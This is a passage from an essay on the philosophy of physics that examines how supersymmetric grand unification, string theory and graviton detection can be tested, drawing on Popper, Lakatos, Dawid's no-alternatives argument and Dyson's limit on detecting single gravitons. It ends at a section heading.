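Theorists developed supersymmetric versions of these models mainly because of a problem with the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. In quantum theory, every particle that interacts with the Higgs boson adds to its mass. If the Standard Model holds up to some energy E, the sum is roughly

(Higgs mass)² ≈ (starting value) + E²/100

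The measured Higgs mass is 125 GeV, so the left side is about 1.6 × 10⁴. If E is 10¹⁶ GeV, the last term is about 10³⁰. The starting value must then be negative and cancel this term to about one part in 10²⁶. Such a coincidence is possible, but in *Symmetry* magazine the physicist Howard Baer compares relying on it to expecting to win the lottery.

Supersymmetry removes the coincidence. Each partner contributes with the opposite sign, and the remainder grows with the square of the partners' masses rather than E². If the partners weigh about 1,000 GeV (1 TeV), the remainder is about 10⁴, close to the measured value. This was the main reason to expect the partners at the LHC.

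The argument relies on naturalness, the principle that a fundamental theory should not need such exact cancellations. In 1980 Gerard 't Hooft proposed that a quantity may be very small only if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetric. Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander point out in *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) that he called this both a "dogma" and a conjecture. Naturalness is an auxiliary assumption. Supersymmetry alone does not fix the partners' masses, so a search that finds nothing near 1 TeV counts against the combination of supersymmetry and naturalness.

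### Longer lifetimes

The partners also change how the strengths of the forces vary with energy. In supersymmetric SU(5), the forces reach equal strength at about 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV, which makes the X boson much heavier. The proton's lifetime grows as the fourth power of that boson's mass, so the predicted lifetime for decay into a positron and a pion rises to between 10³⁵ and 10³⁶ years. If it is 10³⁶ years, one proton would decay this way in Hyper-Kamiokande about every sixteen years. A much larger tank could find such decays, so the test can be designed, but it is not practicable.

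Supersymmetry also adds a faster proton decay. Supersymmetric SU(5) contains heavy particles related to the Higgs boson that let a proton decay into an antineutrino and a kaon, which is similar to a pion but heavier. Hisano gives the lifetime for this decay as proportional to the square of these particles' mass times the square of the supersymmetric partners' mass. If the partners are lighter than about 1 TeV, the simplest model predicts a lifetime of less than 10³² years. Super-Kamiokande had already raised the lower limit above 6 × 10³² years when Murayama and Pierce declared the model excluded in *Not Even Decoupling Can Save Minimal Supersymmetric SU(5)* in 2001. They also showed that the model would still be excluded if some of the partners were very heavy.

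But other theorists found ways to revive the model. Senjanović called it "perfectly viable" in 2009, because the masses of its heaviest particles are uncertain. If the relatives of the Higgs boson are about thirty times heavier than the usual estimate, the proton lasts about a thousand times longer. Hisano instead assumes that most of the partners of quarks and leptons have masses of 100 to 1,000 TeV.

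| Version of SU(5) | Proton decays into | Predicted lifetime (years) | Present limit (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest model, 1974 | positron and pion | about 10³⁰, at most 10³² | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |
| Supersymmetric, through the X boson | positron and pion | 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |
| Supersymmetric, partners below 1 TeV | kaon and antineutrino | less than 10³² | 6.6 × 10³³ |
| The same, with heavier relatives of the Higgs boson | kaon and antineutrino | 10³³ to 10³⁴ | 6.6 × 10³³ |
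| Supersymmetric, partners at 100 to 1,000 TeV | kaon and antineutrino | long enough to pass the limit | 6.6 × 10³³ |

Hisano's heavier partners keep the model viable, but they remove part of what had made supersymmetry attractive. Making the partners a hundred times heavier lengthens the proton's life by a factor of ten thousand, and it makes the remainder in the Higgs mass larger by the same factor.

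### No partners at the collider

The LHC began regular operation in 2010. Its experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012 but have not found any supersymmetric partners. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (King 2025) reports that searches exclude stops, the partners of the top quark, up to about 1 TeV. They also exclude, up to about 850 GeV, pairs of charginos and neutralinos, which are mixtures of the partners of the Higgs boson and of the particles that carry the weak and electromagnetic forces. For gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force, the limits exceed 2 TeV. These limits depend on assumptions about how the partners decay, and lighter partners could still escape detection if their decays released little energy. An upgrade of the collider should extend the search for stops and for charginos and neutralinos beyond 1.5 TeV.

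Baer, a supporter of supersymmetry, blames "overly optimistic naturalness calculations" for the early promises. He argues that a correct calculation allows heavier superpartners, and that finding them will take a more powerful LHC or a new collider. Hisano still supports supersymmetry but accepts that the Higgs mass involves some coincidence. Other theorists have gone back to grand unified theories without supersymmetry. King writes that physicists now regard the naturalness arguments that helped justify the LHC "with suspicion", and that there is no widely accepted argument that new particles exist below 100 TeV. The proposed collider that could reach that energy would not run before the 2070s.

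Some supersymmetric models cannot be adjusted in this way. *Proton Decay and Cosmology Strongly Constrain the Minimal SU(5) Supergravity Model* (Lopez, Nanopoulos and Pois, 1992) describes a version with only five adjustable numbers. It required a proton lifetime of at most about 10³³ years, a Higgs boson lighter than about 100 GeV and a chargino below 225 GeV. Super-Kamiokande's limit on proton decay into kaons and the measured Higgs mass each contradict the model, so it was falsifiable and has been shown to be false.

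### Were the changes evasive?

Popper's rule against ad hoc changes allows a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system easier to refute. His example of an unacceptable one was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that objects shrink in the direction of their motion. The proposal explained why Michelson had found no effect of the Earth's motion on light, but Popper thought it had no other testable consequence. He later admitted that he was wrong, because experimenters could test the contraction in other ways.

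The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Popper's rule should apply to a series of theories rather than to a single change. In a 1970 essay, he described a research programme as a "hard core" of claims that its followers do not give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and experiments confirm some of them, and degenerating if the adjustments only account for results that others have already found. For supersymmetric unification, the hard core is that the forces have a common origin and that every particle has a partner, while the masses and the choice of symmetry group are part of the protective belt.

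The move to supersymmetry passes both tests. The longer lifetime followed from work published in 1981, before IMB and Kamiokande had excluded anything, so, as supporters point out, it was not invented to escape their results. Theorists had adopted supersymmetry because of the Higgs mass. The same work predicted 0.23 for a number that compares the weak and electromagnetic forces, when measurements gave 0.21. Senjanović, who took part in the work, recalls that he and William Marciano could defend the higher value only by supposing that the top quark, then undiscovered, was very heavy. Experiments at the LEP collider in Geneva confirmed 0.23 about ten years later, and the top quark did turn out to be heavy. Evidence other than the proton decay searches also counted against the simplest SU(5) model. In that model, the three forces do not meet at one energy, and neutrinos have no mass, though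 real neutrinos do.

Supporters can also give independent reasons for the heavier partners. Hisano notes that light partners were a problem from the start because they tend to make certain rare processes happen faster than experiments measure. The Higgs boson is also too heavy for the simplest supersymmetric model unless the stops weigh at least several TeV. Raising the masses solves both problems and slows the kaon decay. The new version's predictions include dark matter particles of about 1 or 3 TeV, which future searches may be able to detect.

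This reply is weaker than the one about 1981. Physicists had known of the rare processes for decades, but most still expected partners near 1 TeV and hoped that some other mechanism would suppress the effects. They changed their minds after the LHC results. Nobody has yet confirmed any of the new predictions. By Lakatos's standard, the programme was progressive until the early 1990s and has been degenerating since, at least for now. Because some degenerating programmes have recovered, he did not conclude that scientists should leave them. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, which Lakatos never set, scientists cannot use the standard to decide what to do.

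At a meeting in Japan in 2002, Masatoshi Koshiba, who had led the Kamiokande experiment, asked theorists, "Why are you still studying GUTs and SUSY, which have been already excluded?" (GUTs are grand unified theories and SUSY is supersymmetry.) Experiments had excluded the simplest models but could not exclude the general ideas, because each idea has many models. *On Unification and Nucleon Decay in Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories* mentions a variant of SU(5) in which the proton may not decay at all. One clear decay would confirm the bare claim that protons eventually decay, but no observation could refute it, since anyone who finds no decays can suppose a longer lifetime.

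Asking to wait for better equipment is therefore reasonable only if the model determines how much better the equipment must be. The 1974 model and the model with five adjustable numbers both did. Senjanović wrote in 2009 that most models predict a proton lifetime of at most 10³⁵ years, which Hyper-Kamiokande may reach after about twenty years, though he called the figure for minimal supersymmetric SU(5) "not hard". He also warned that without experiments the field would "turn into metaphysics". If Hyper-Kamiokande finds nothing, the models' supporters will have to say whether they still accept 10³⁵ years as an upper limit, and their answer would be more convincing if they gave it before 2028.

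## String theory: how to judge a theory whose direct test lies far out of reach

String theory is an attempt to describe all particles and forces, including gravity, as vibrations of tiny strings. Physicists have worked on it for more than fifty years, and no experiment has confirmed or refuted it. Its most distinctive effects should appear at about 10¹⁵ times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. Many of its supporters trust it anyway, and the philosopher Richard Dawid argues that some of their reasons count as evidence. Others think the theory may be worth working on even if there isn't good reason to believe it.

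### Where the effects should appear

In string theory the basic objects are one-dimensional strings rather than points. A string can vibrate in many ways, and from a distance each vibration looks like a different kind of particle. One of these particles has the properties of the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity. This is the theory's main attraction, because physicists have found it very hard to combine gravity with quantum mechanics. The best-understood version works only in ten dimensions, nine of space and one of time, so six of the space dimensions must be too small for anyone to have noticed.

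Gravity between particles is negligible at the LHC. To see where it stops being negligible, compare two lengths. Quantum mechanics associates a length of about ħc/E with a collision of energy E. General relativity associates a length of about GE/c⁴ with the same energy, which is roughly the size of a black hole that contains it. As the energy rises, the quantum length shrinks and the gravitational length grows. They are equal at the Planck energy:

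E = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

The Planck energy is about as much energy as a full tank of petrol holds, concentrated in one collision. The corresponding length is about 1.6 × 10⁻³³ centimetres.

Most versions of string theory place the energy of a string's higher vibrations not far below the Planck energy. If the strings interact weakly, experiments at that energy should find a series of increasingly heavy particles, with the squares of their masses rising in equal steps. Failure to find this series would contradict these versions, so they are falsifiable by Popper's criterion. At much lower energies a string behaves like a point, so its behaviour does not distinguish string theory from ordinary particle physics.

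The number of possible versions of string theory also makes it hard to test with low-energy experiments. As *Applications of Flux Compactifications in F-Theory* (2026) explains, the theory has no adjustable numbers except the energy scale of the strings, but the extra dimensions can curl up in at least 10²⁷²⁰⁰⁰ ways. Physicists call this set the landscape, and some take it to describe many separate universes. Each possibility implies its own particles and forces, and nobody knows which one, if any, matches our universe. If an experiment rules out one version, supporters can turn to another.

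### A collider for the Planck energy

With magnets of a given strength, the size of a ring must grow in proportion to the energy of the particles. The LHC is 27 kilometres round and collides protons at 13,600 GeV, so the calculation is short:

1.2 × 10¹⁹ / 13,600 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴

27 km × 9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁶ km ≈ 2,500 light years

Even that ring would not work, because charged particles radiate energy when they travel in a curve. In a ring of a given size, the energy a particle loses on each turn grows as the fourth power of its energy. *Some Speculations on the Ultimate Planck Energy* considers a ring as large as the visible universe, where a proton with the Planck energy would lose all of it within 10⁻¹⁴ of a turn, and an electron even sooner. A ring of 2,500 light years curves far more sharply, so particles would lose their energy even faster.

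A straight accelerator avoids this problem. Its length is the energy divided by the energy that a particle gains per metre, which depends on the electric field. *Potential and Issues for Future Accelerators and Ultimate Colliders* (2018) lists the fields that different methods could provide, and these give the following lengths:

| Electric field (volts per metre) | Source of the field | Length needed |
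|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | The best conventional accelerators | 13,000 light years |
| 10¹¹ | The strongest laser-plasma devices | 13 light years |
| 10¹⁸ | No known device | 12 million kilometres |

A field slightly above 10¹⁸ volts per metre would start producing electrons and positrons from empty space, so there is little point in assuming a stronger one. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (Zimmermann, 2018) also gives a length of about ten million kilometres, and repeats an earlier judgement that such a machine is "not an inconceivable task for an advanced technological society".

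The particles would also have to hit each other. *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?* puts the cross-section for a Planck-energy collision at about 10⁻⁶⁶ square centimetres. The LHC's beams deliver roughly 2 × 10³⁴ chances per square centimetre per second. With beams of that quality, the rate would be

2 × 10³⁴ × 10⁻⁶⁶ = 2 × 10⁻³² per second

or about one collision in 10²⁴ years. Reines and Cowan overcame a tiny cross-section with an intense source and a large tank, but here the intensity would have to rise along with the energy. *High energy particle colliders* (2012) finds that the opposite tends to happen, because a beam of more energetic particles uses more power. At very high energies, a limit on power keeps the collision rate per unit of cross-section level at best, or makes it fall.

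More money would help only a little. *Ultimate Colliders* (2023) estimates that raising a collider's budget from about three to about ten times the cost of the LHC would increase the attainable energy by a factor of three to ten. *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?* examines idealised machines and finds that they would be larger than the universe, break under their own forces or collapse into black holes.

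So the test may be physically possible, though even that is uncertain, but nobody can design it in any useful sense. Nobody can give error estimates like Weiss's for a machine millions of kilometres long that runs at the limit of what empty space can withstand. This conclusion rests partly on known laws, unlike Comte's claim about the stars.

### Gravity at short distances

Extra dimensions might be much larger than the Planck length. Gravity would then spread into them, and at distances smaller than their size it would be stronger than Newton's law predicts. The Planck energy in the formula above is calculated from the strength of gravity at long distances, so it would overestimate the energy at which gravity becomes strong. In the late 1990s theorists suggested that this energy might be as low as 1,000 GeV. The LHC could then have produced gravitons that escaped into the extra dimensions,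 or microscopic black holes, but its experiments have found neither.

A newer proposal, the "dark dimension", involves a single large extra dimension. Anchordoqui and Lüst (2026), in *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal*, review the argument. It connects the size R of this dimension with the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. In suitable units that density is Λ ≈ (0.002 eV)⁴, and the proposal is that

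R ~ ħc / Λ^(1/4) ≈ 0.1 millimetres

Experimenters can check this by measuring the attraction between small objects very close together. They look for an extra term in the gravitational energy of two masses:

V(r) = −(G m₁m₂ / r) × (1 + α e^(−r/λ))

Here λ is the range of the extra force and α is its strength, which is 2 if the dimension forms a circle and 1 if it is a line with two ends. The measurements exclude ranges above about 30 micrometres for the circle and 40 for the line. A dimension of 0.1 millimetres is therefore ruled out. But the formula gives the size only up to an unknown factor, and supporters now expect about ten micrometres.

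If experimenters reached one micrometre and found no deviation, the unknown factor would have to be about a hundredth, and the proposal would no longer explain much about dark energy. This result would not count against string theory, because in most versions the extra dimensions are far smaller. Finding the dimension would be a historic discovery, but strings would remain out of reach of colliders, because gravity would become strong at about 4 × 10⁸ GeV, 30,000 times the energy of the LHC.

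### Dark energy and the swampland

Other theorists look for low-energy theories that no version of string theory allows. The "swampland" is their name for theories that look consistent but cannot be combined with quantum gravity. Their proposed rules for recognising such theories are conjectures, based largely on patterns in the examples they have worked out.

The conjecture that astronomers can most easily test concerns dark energy. In standard cosmology dark energy is a cosmological constant, a positive energy density that never changes. String theorists have tried for decades to construct a universe of this kind, which they call a de Sitter universe, and in Anchordoqui and Lüst's judgement no attempt has fully succeeded. The de Sitter conjecture turns this difficulty into a rule. Suppose that the energy density V depends on the value of some field. Then V must either slope steeply or curve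 downwards like the top of a hill:

M |V′| / V ≥ c  or  −M² V″ / V ≥ c′

M is a form of the Planck energy, V′ is the slope, V″ is the curvature, and c and c′ are positive numbers of about 1. A cosmological constant violates the rule because its V′ and V″ are both zero.

Since 2021 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona has mapped tens of millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 480 million light years apart, after allowing for the expansion since then, and astronomers use this distance as a ruler to trace how fast the universe has expanded. They describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 at all times. To allow for change, they fit

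w = w₀ + w_a × z/(1 + z)

where z measures how far back in time they are looking. DESI's 2025 results, combined with the cosmic microwave background, gave w₀ = −0.42 ± 0.21 and w_a = −1.75 ± 0.58. This differs from a cosmological constant by 3.1 standard deviations. When the team added observations of supernovae, the figure ranged from 2.8 to 4.2, depending on the sample. Astronomers have since recalibrated the supernovae, and all three samples now give about 3.2 or 3.3.

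Anchordoqui and Lüst consider this evidence strong but not yet conclusive. They also report reasons for caution. Some statistical analyses find little or no preference for changing dark energy. The preference falls to between 1.4 and 2.4 standard deviations if astronomers include measurements of today's expansion rate from nearby objects, which disagree with the rate inferred from the early universe. The best fit also makes w less than −1 in the distant past, which an ordinary field rolling down a slope cannot produce. They reply that this may be an artefact of the simple formula for w, because some ordinary field models fit the data.

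If the trend disappears and dark energy proves constant, that will count strongly against the de Sitter conjecture. String theory would survive, because nobody has derived the conjecture from it in general. Anchordoqui and Lüst's derivation works only where strings interact weakly, and it relies on another swampland conjecture. Some string theorists think de Sitter universes exist in the landscape and would welcome evidence that dark energy is constant. If dark energy is changing, that supports the conjecture but does little to support string theory, since physicists can describe a changing field without strings.

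### A family of five

*How to Falsify String Theory at a Collider* (Baumgart, Christeas and colleagues, 2024) proposes a discovery that would contradict every known version of string theory. The weak nuclear force groups particles into families. The electron and its neutrino, for example, form a family of two. The discovery would be a single new family of five or more, with no other new particles. Baumgart and colleagues conjecture that string theory can never produce this. In the simplest string models, a matter particle is a string with two ends, and each end carries one label that determines how the particle responds to a force. A family of five would need four labels. More elaborate models reach families of four. When theorists do obtain larger families, lighter particles in smaller families come with them.

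Such a family would be fairly easy to recognise. Its members would have electric charges from −2 to +2, and the heavier, charged ones would quickly decay into the neutral one. A singly charged member would travel about two centimetres on average before decaying into the neutral member and a pion too slow to notice, so its track would stop in the middle of the detector. Baumgart and colleagues reanalysed a search for vanishing tracks at the LHC and concluded that a family of five must be heavier than 675 GeV. They expect the upgraded collider to extend the search to about 800 GeV. If the neutral member makes up dark matter, as some physicists have suggested, its mass is probably about 14,000 GeV, and finding it would take a larger collider or a dark matter detector.

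This is the closest of the three proposals to a test of string theory itself. But Baumgart and colleagues write only that the discovery would falsify the "known" landscape. They have not ruled out an unknown version that could produce the family, so a supporter of string theory could still look for one. If experimenters never find such a family, string theory gains almost no support, because the Standard Model does not contain one either.

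### Falsifiable in principle

The German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder holds that a theory can be falsifiable in principle but not in practice, and gives string theory as the obvious example. In her view, physicists need not drop such theories, because nobody knows what future technology will allow. Predictions that nobody can measure today are still worth making, and any deadline for producing them would be arbitrary. But she thinks a line of research should end if the people working on it stop trying to derive predictions. She also thinks that, with occasional exceptions, physicists should leave the detailed design of far-future detectors to science fiction.

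The demand that researchers keep trying to derive predictions is reasonable, and the work on the swampland meets it. The advice about detectors is harder to apply, since it might have discouraged Weiss's design study. It suits the Planck collider better, because nobody knows how to make most of the parts it would need.

Kragh finds that most string theorists think theories must ultimately be judged by experiment, and ask only that their predictions be testable in principle. The dispute is about what to believe until those tests can be done.

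### Dawid's three arguments

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that physicists can have good reason to trust a theory before anyone tests its predictions. Dawid does not mean elegance or a strong gut feeling, which are too vague and subjective to count as evidence. Three kinds of observation about the history of research do count:

- *No alternatives.* Scientists have searched hard and for a long time for another theory that solves the same problem, and have found none.
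- *Past success.* Earlier theories in the same field that scientists trusted for similar reasons mostly passed their tests later.
- *Unexpected explanations.* A theory that scientists built to solve one problem turns out to solve others as well.

String theory's supporters can point to all three. They think no other known theory unifies gravity with the other forces. Most physicists were confident of the Higgs mechanism long before the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012. String theory began as a theory of the strong nuclear force, until theorists noticed that it contained a graviton.

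According to Dawid, these observations matter because each is more likely if only a few theories can fit the data. If there are no alternatives, nobody will find one. If there are few, scientists will often hit on the right theory, so their record will be good. If there are fewer possible theories than problems, each theory must solve several problems on average. The theory scientists have found is also more likely to be right if only a few fit.

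"Confirmation" here means an increase in a theory's probability. Critics such as the physicist Carlo Rovelli object that the word suggests a theory needs no further testing. Dawid replies that confirmation without direct tests has never been conclusive in any science, and he does not expect it to become conclusive in physics.

Dawid also defines success narrowly. A theory is viable within a given range, such as up to a certain energy, if it agrees with all the data that anyone could collect there. This makes the argument awkward to apply to string theory. String theory is almost certain to be viable up to the energy of the LHC because it makes few specific predictions there, and Dawid accepts that viability means nothing in such a case. For a claim of viability to be informative, the range must extend towards the Planck energy, where nobody knows how to collect the data.

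### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that failing to find an alternative raises a theory's probability under fairly weak conditions. They use four variables:

- T: the theory agrees with all past and future observations. (It need not be true in any deeper sense.)
- Y: the number of alternatives that meet the same requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments.
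- D: how hard the problem is for the scientists working on it, given their abilities and resources.
- F: the scientists have not found an alternative.

The theorem has five conditions:

1. For anyone who already knows Y, learning F does not change the probability of T.
2. D and Y are independent.
3. F does not become more likely as the number of alternatives grows, or less likely as the problem gets harder.
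4. T does not become more likely as the number of alternatives grows.
5. At least two values of Y are possible for which the smaller value makes T strictly more likely and, at some level of difficulty, also makes F strictly more likely.

It follows that P(T | F) > P(T). The proof comes down to one equation. Let yᵢ be the probability that there are i alternatives, dⱼ the probability that the difficulty is j, tᵢ the probability of T given i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the probability of F given both. Then

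P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over all i, j and k. If i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, and if i is larger, neither can be positive. The product is therefore never negative, and condition 5 ensures that it is positive at least once. A second version of the theorem allows for infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are infinitely many.

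For a simple example, suppose that a physicist gives a probability of 0.3 to there being few alternatives and 0.7 to there being many. T has a probability of 0.5 if there are few and 0.05 if there are many. The chance that a search finds nothing is 0.8 if there are few and 0.4 if there are many. Before the search,

P(T) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185

The search finds nothing. The probability of this was

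P(F) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

so the physicist should now believe that there are few alternatives with probability 0.24/0.52 ≈ 0.46. The new probability of the theory is

P(T | F) ≈ 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.05 ≈ 0.26

The failed search has made the theory more credible, but the physicist should still think it is probably wrong.

### How much does a failed search show?

The theorem guarantees an increase but not a large one, and Dawid and colleagues point out the main reason: scientists may have found no alternative because the problem is too hard for them. Suppose in the example that the problem is equally likely to be moderate or hard. If it is moderate, the chance of finding no alternative is 0.7 if few alternatives exist and 0.1 if many do. If it is hard, the chances are 0.9 and 0.7. These average to the earlier figures of 0.8 and 0.4. When the search finds nothing, the probability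 that the problem is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.73, a proportionally larger increase than the theory's. A physicist who was already sure that the problem was hard, as most people who work on quantum gravity are, would raise the theory's probability only from 0.185 to 0.21.

The starting probabilities matter just as much, as the same calculation with other numbers shows:

| Assumption | P(T) before the search | P(T) after finding nothing |
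|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.185 | 0.26 |
| The problem is certainly hard | 0.185 | 0.21 |
| Few people search, so the chances of finding nothing are 0.95 and 0.9 | 0.185 | 0.19 |
| The probability of few alternatives starts at 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.059 |
| Past success has raised the probability of few alternatives to 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Tushar Menon, in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), objected that the argument is significant only for someone who chooses implausible starting probabilities. Dawid answered in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful field of research. In a reply subtitled *An Empiricist Note*, van Basshuysen (2015) argued that the proof can persuade only those who already accept confirmation without direct tests. The condition that D and Y are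 independent is less of a problem, since Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general theorem that relaxes it.

Dawid's main answer to these worries is to combine the arguments. If scientists in a field were not clever enough to find alternatives, their favoured theories would often have failed experimental tests. A good record in such tests therefore suggests that alternatives really are scarce, as in the last row of the table. Dawid accepts that none of the three arguments is strong alone, and *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) repeats that a significant case needs at least two of them.

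Dawid's record of past theories includes the Standard Model and the Higgs boson, but a fair record should also include two failures, the simplest SU(5) theory and the expectation that supersymmetric particles would appear at the LHC. Kragh compares string theory with a failed theory from Victorian physics. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are knotted vortices in an all-pervading fluid. Many leading physicists admired the idea because it promised to explain all matter with a single substance and almost no further assumptions. It stimulated the mathematics of knots but was wrong about atoms. Dawid concedes that string theory is much harder and less well understood than the Standard Model, so the Standard Model's success may not carry over. String theory's unexpected explanations are supposed to fill this gap by showing that physicists understand the subject well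 enough to judge what alternatives it allows.

A biased search also weakens the argument. If most theorists work on one approach, they will find few alternatives to it, however many exist. In the table, the theory gains almost nothing when few people search. Daniele Oriti, who works on a different approach to quantum gravity, argues in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that physicists should deliberately develop many competing theories. Oriti also observes that careful scientists rarely claim to have no alternative at all, and usually mean only that their theory is the best available, which is a weaker premise. Loop quantum gravity is an established rival account of gravity, though it does not try to unify all the forces. Whether it counts as an alternative depends on what the theory must explain, and Dawid and colleagues leave that decision to the scientific community, much of which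 works on string theory in this field.

Dawid's theorem assumes an intense search for alternatives. If the search was biased, string theory may not satisfy that premise, though this would not count against the theorem itself. The past-success argument is only a partial answer, because a good record under one pattern of research is weak evidence about a later period in which the effort may have been more concentrated.

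### Working on a theory without accepting it

In a 1977 book, Laudan, who later wanted to abandon the demarcation problem, distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. This distinction avoids much of the dispute. He argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems, but may reasonably pursue a weaker one if it is solving new problems faster than its rivals, because otherwise no new theory could get started.

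Laudan's example was John Dalton's atomic theory. In the early nineteenth century it had serious difficulties, and the established theory of chemical attraction had a century of successes. But Dalton's theory predicted that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, so it gave chemists many quantities to measure.

Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, finds the rate of progress an unreliable guide to a theory's promise, because past progress may not continue and the result depends on which years one counts. Fischer instead emphasizes promising experiments, which Dalton's theory had and string theory lacks. Philosophers have mostly asked what makes a theory promising and have neglected experiments. But a theory's ability to solve empirical problems depends on whether anyone can test its predictions, so its promise depends on that of the experiments. The naturalness argument mattered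 so much in particle physics because it gave physicists hope that the LHC would find something new.

Fischer compares costs and benefits with a simple formula:

worth of pursuing a project = expected gain in knowledge − cost

Nobody can put exact numbers into it, but it does help with comparisons. The Planck collider would cost an enormous amount and have almost no chance of producing data. Fischer describes it as a ten-million-kilometre machine built "with current technology", but Zimmermann's calculation, which Fischer cites, assumes electric fields far stronger than any that exist. Theoretical work on strings costs little more than salaries, and it may produce useful results without a collider. Baumgart and colleagues note that physicists use string theory as a tool for studying other theories, especially strongly interacting ones. It could be worth pursuing as a tool even if it is false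 as a description of nature.

King puts more weight on what experimenters can do now. The LHC has found no sign of new physics, and no more powerful collider is due for decades. King argues that this gives physicists good reason to prefer models that are radically new or easy to test immediately, even if they are narrow, complicated and ad hoc. Theories whose effects lie beyond the available energies are unlikely to produce much empirical progress. Even the 90-kilometre ring proposed to follow the LHC would fall short of the Planck energy by a factor of about 10¹⁴.

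King's case for immediate testability is persuasive as a description of particle physics in the 2020s, and King limits the advice to present conditions. A permanent rule of this kind would have counted against gravitational-wave detectors in 1972. Tracy Slatyer, who looks for signs of dark matter, told *Symmetry* that she prefers questions that data can answer within her lifetime, but that these are not the only good scientific questions.

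Dawid does not think that deciding whether a theory is worth pursuing can replace deciding whether to believe it. Practical reasons for choosing a project often conflict, and they settle the choice only if the rival theories are about equally likely to succeed. The best reason to spend decades on a theory is that it is probably viable. Fundamental physics also aims at knowledge rather than useful products, so a well-founded estimate of a theory's probability is worth having for its own sake, just as it is worth knowing that an impact probably killed the dinosaurs.

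This shows that a theory's probability matters when physicists decide whether to pursue it, but not that the probability has to be high. A physicist who gives string theory a probability of 0.1 may still work on it if success would teach us a great deal. A field can also pursue theories that contradict one another, though it cannot accept them all. If more physicists worked on rivals and still found nothing that matched string theory, the no-alternatives argument would become stronger, while finding a match would show that physicists had been too confident.

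The cheapest way to make string theory easier to test may be to prove something about it rather than build a machine, as it was for local hidden variables. If someone derived the de Sitter conjecture from string theory, telescope observations showing that dark energy is constant could refute the theory. If someone proved that string theory cannot contain an isolated family of five particles, a few vanishing tracks in a collider might be enough to refute it. Baumgart and colleagues think that a complete proof would require a much deeper understanding of quantum gravity, but hope that a proof for weakly interacting strings is possible sooner. Supporters could still reject a refutation based on the weaker proof, because strings in our universe might interact strongly.

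## Single gravitons and the quantum nature of gravity: can the laws of nature forbid a test?

If gravity obeys quantum mechanics, a gravitational wave can gain or lose energy only in fixed amounts, each carried by one graviton. Nobody has detected a graviton, and in 2012 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that the laws of nature might make detecting one impossible. Physicists have since proposed a detector that might register single gravitons, and a different experiment that would test whether gravity is quantum without detecting any. Neither is possible with present equipment, and physicists disagree about what either would show.

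### One graviton in a wave

For a wave of frequency f, the energy of one graviton is

E = 2πħf

A single graviton at 100 hertz has an energy of 4 × 10⁻¹³ electronvolts, and a photon of visible light has about five trillion times as much. String theory contains gravitons, but applying the usual rules of quantum mechanics to weak gravitational waves is enough to predict them. Pikovski (2026) writes in *Demystifying graviton detection* that any successful theory of quantum gravity should contain them too.

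LIGO has detected gravitational waves but not gravitons. A wave with a frequency of 1,000 hertz and a strain of 10⁻²² has about 2 × 10³⁵ gravitons in a cube one wavelength (300 kilometres) across, according to a formula in Carney, Domcke and Rodd (2023), *Graviton detection and the quantization of gravity*, so one more or less makes no measurable difference. Quanta Magazine (2024) compares detecting a graviton to noticing the effect of a single molecule in an ocean wave. General relativity, which has no gravitons, predicts everything LIGO has recorded.

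### Dyson's mirrors

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Incompatible Worldviews Can Coexist*, Dyson considers whether an ideal version of LIGO could detect a single graviton in a universe with no other noise. He concludes that its mirrors would have to be so heavy that they would collapse into a black hole.

The calculation is short if we leave out numerical factors. A graviton that fills a region about one wavelength λ across produces a strain of about ℓ/λ, where ℓ = √(ħG/c³) is the Planck length. Two mirrors a distance D apart then move relative to each other by about ℓD/λ. Making D longer than the wavelength does not help, so the movement is at most about ℓ. To notice it, the experimenter must know the mirrors' positions to within ℓ for at least the time D/c that light takes to travel between them. But quantum mechanics makes the position of a free mass M uncertain by at least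 √(ħt/M) after a time t. The experiment therefore requires

ħD/(cM) < ℓ² = ħG/c³

D < GM/c²

A mass M that fits into a region of size GM/c² is a black hole. For arms as long as LIGO's, M would have to be more than 5 × 10³⁰ kilograms, nearly three times the mass of the Sun.

Dyson hypothesized that no conceivable apparatus can detect a single graviton. If so, he wrote, theories of quantum gravity would be "untestable and scientifically meaningless". He was more cautious in a lecture the same year, *Is a Graviton Detectable?*, where he said he could prove the result only for detectors like LIGO and that the question remained open for two other kinds he had examined.

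### A detector as heavy as Jupiter

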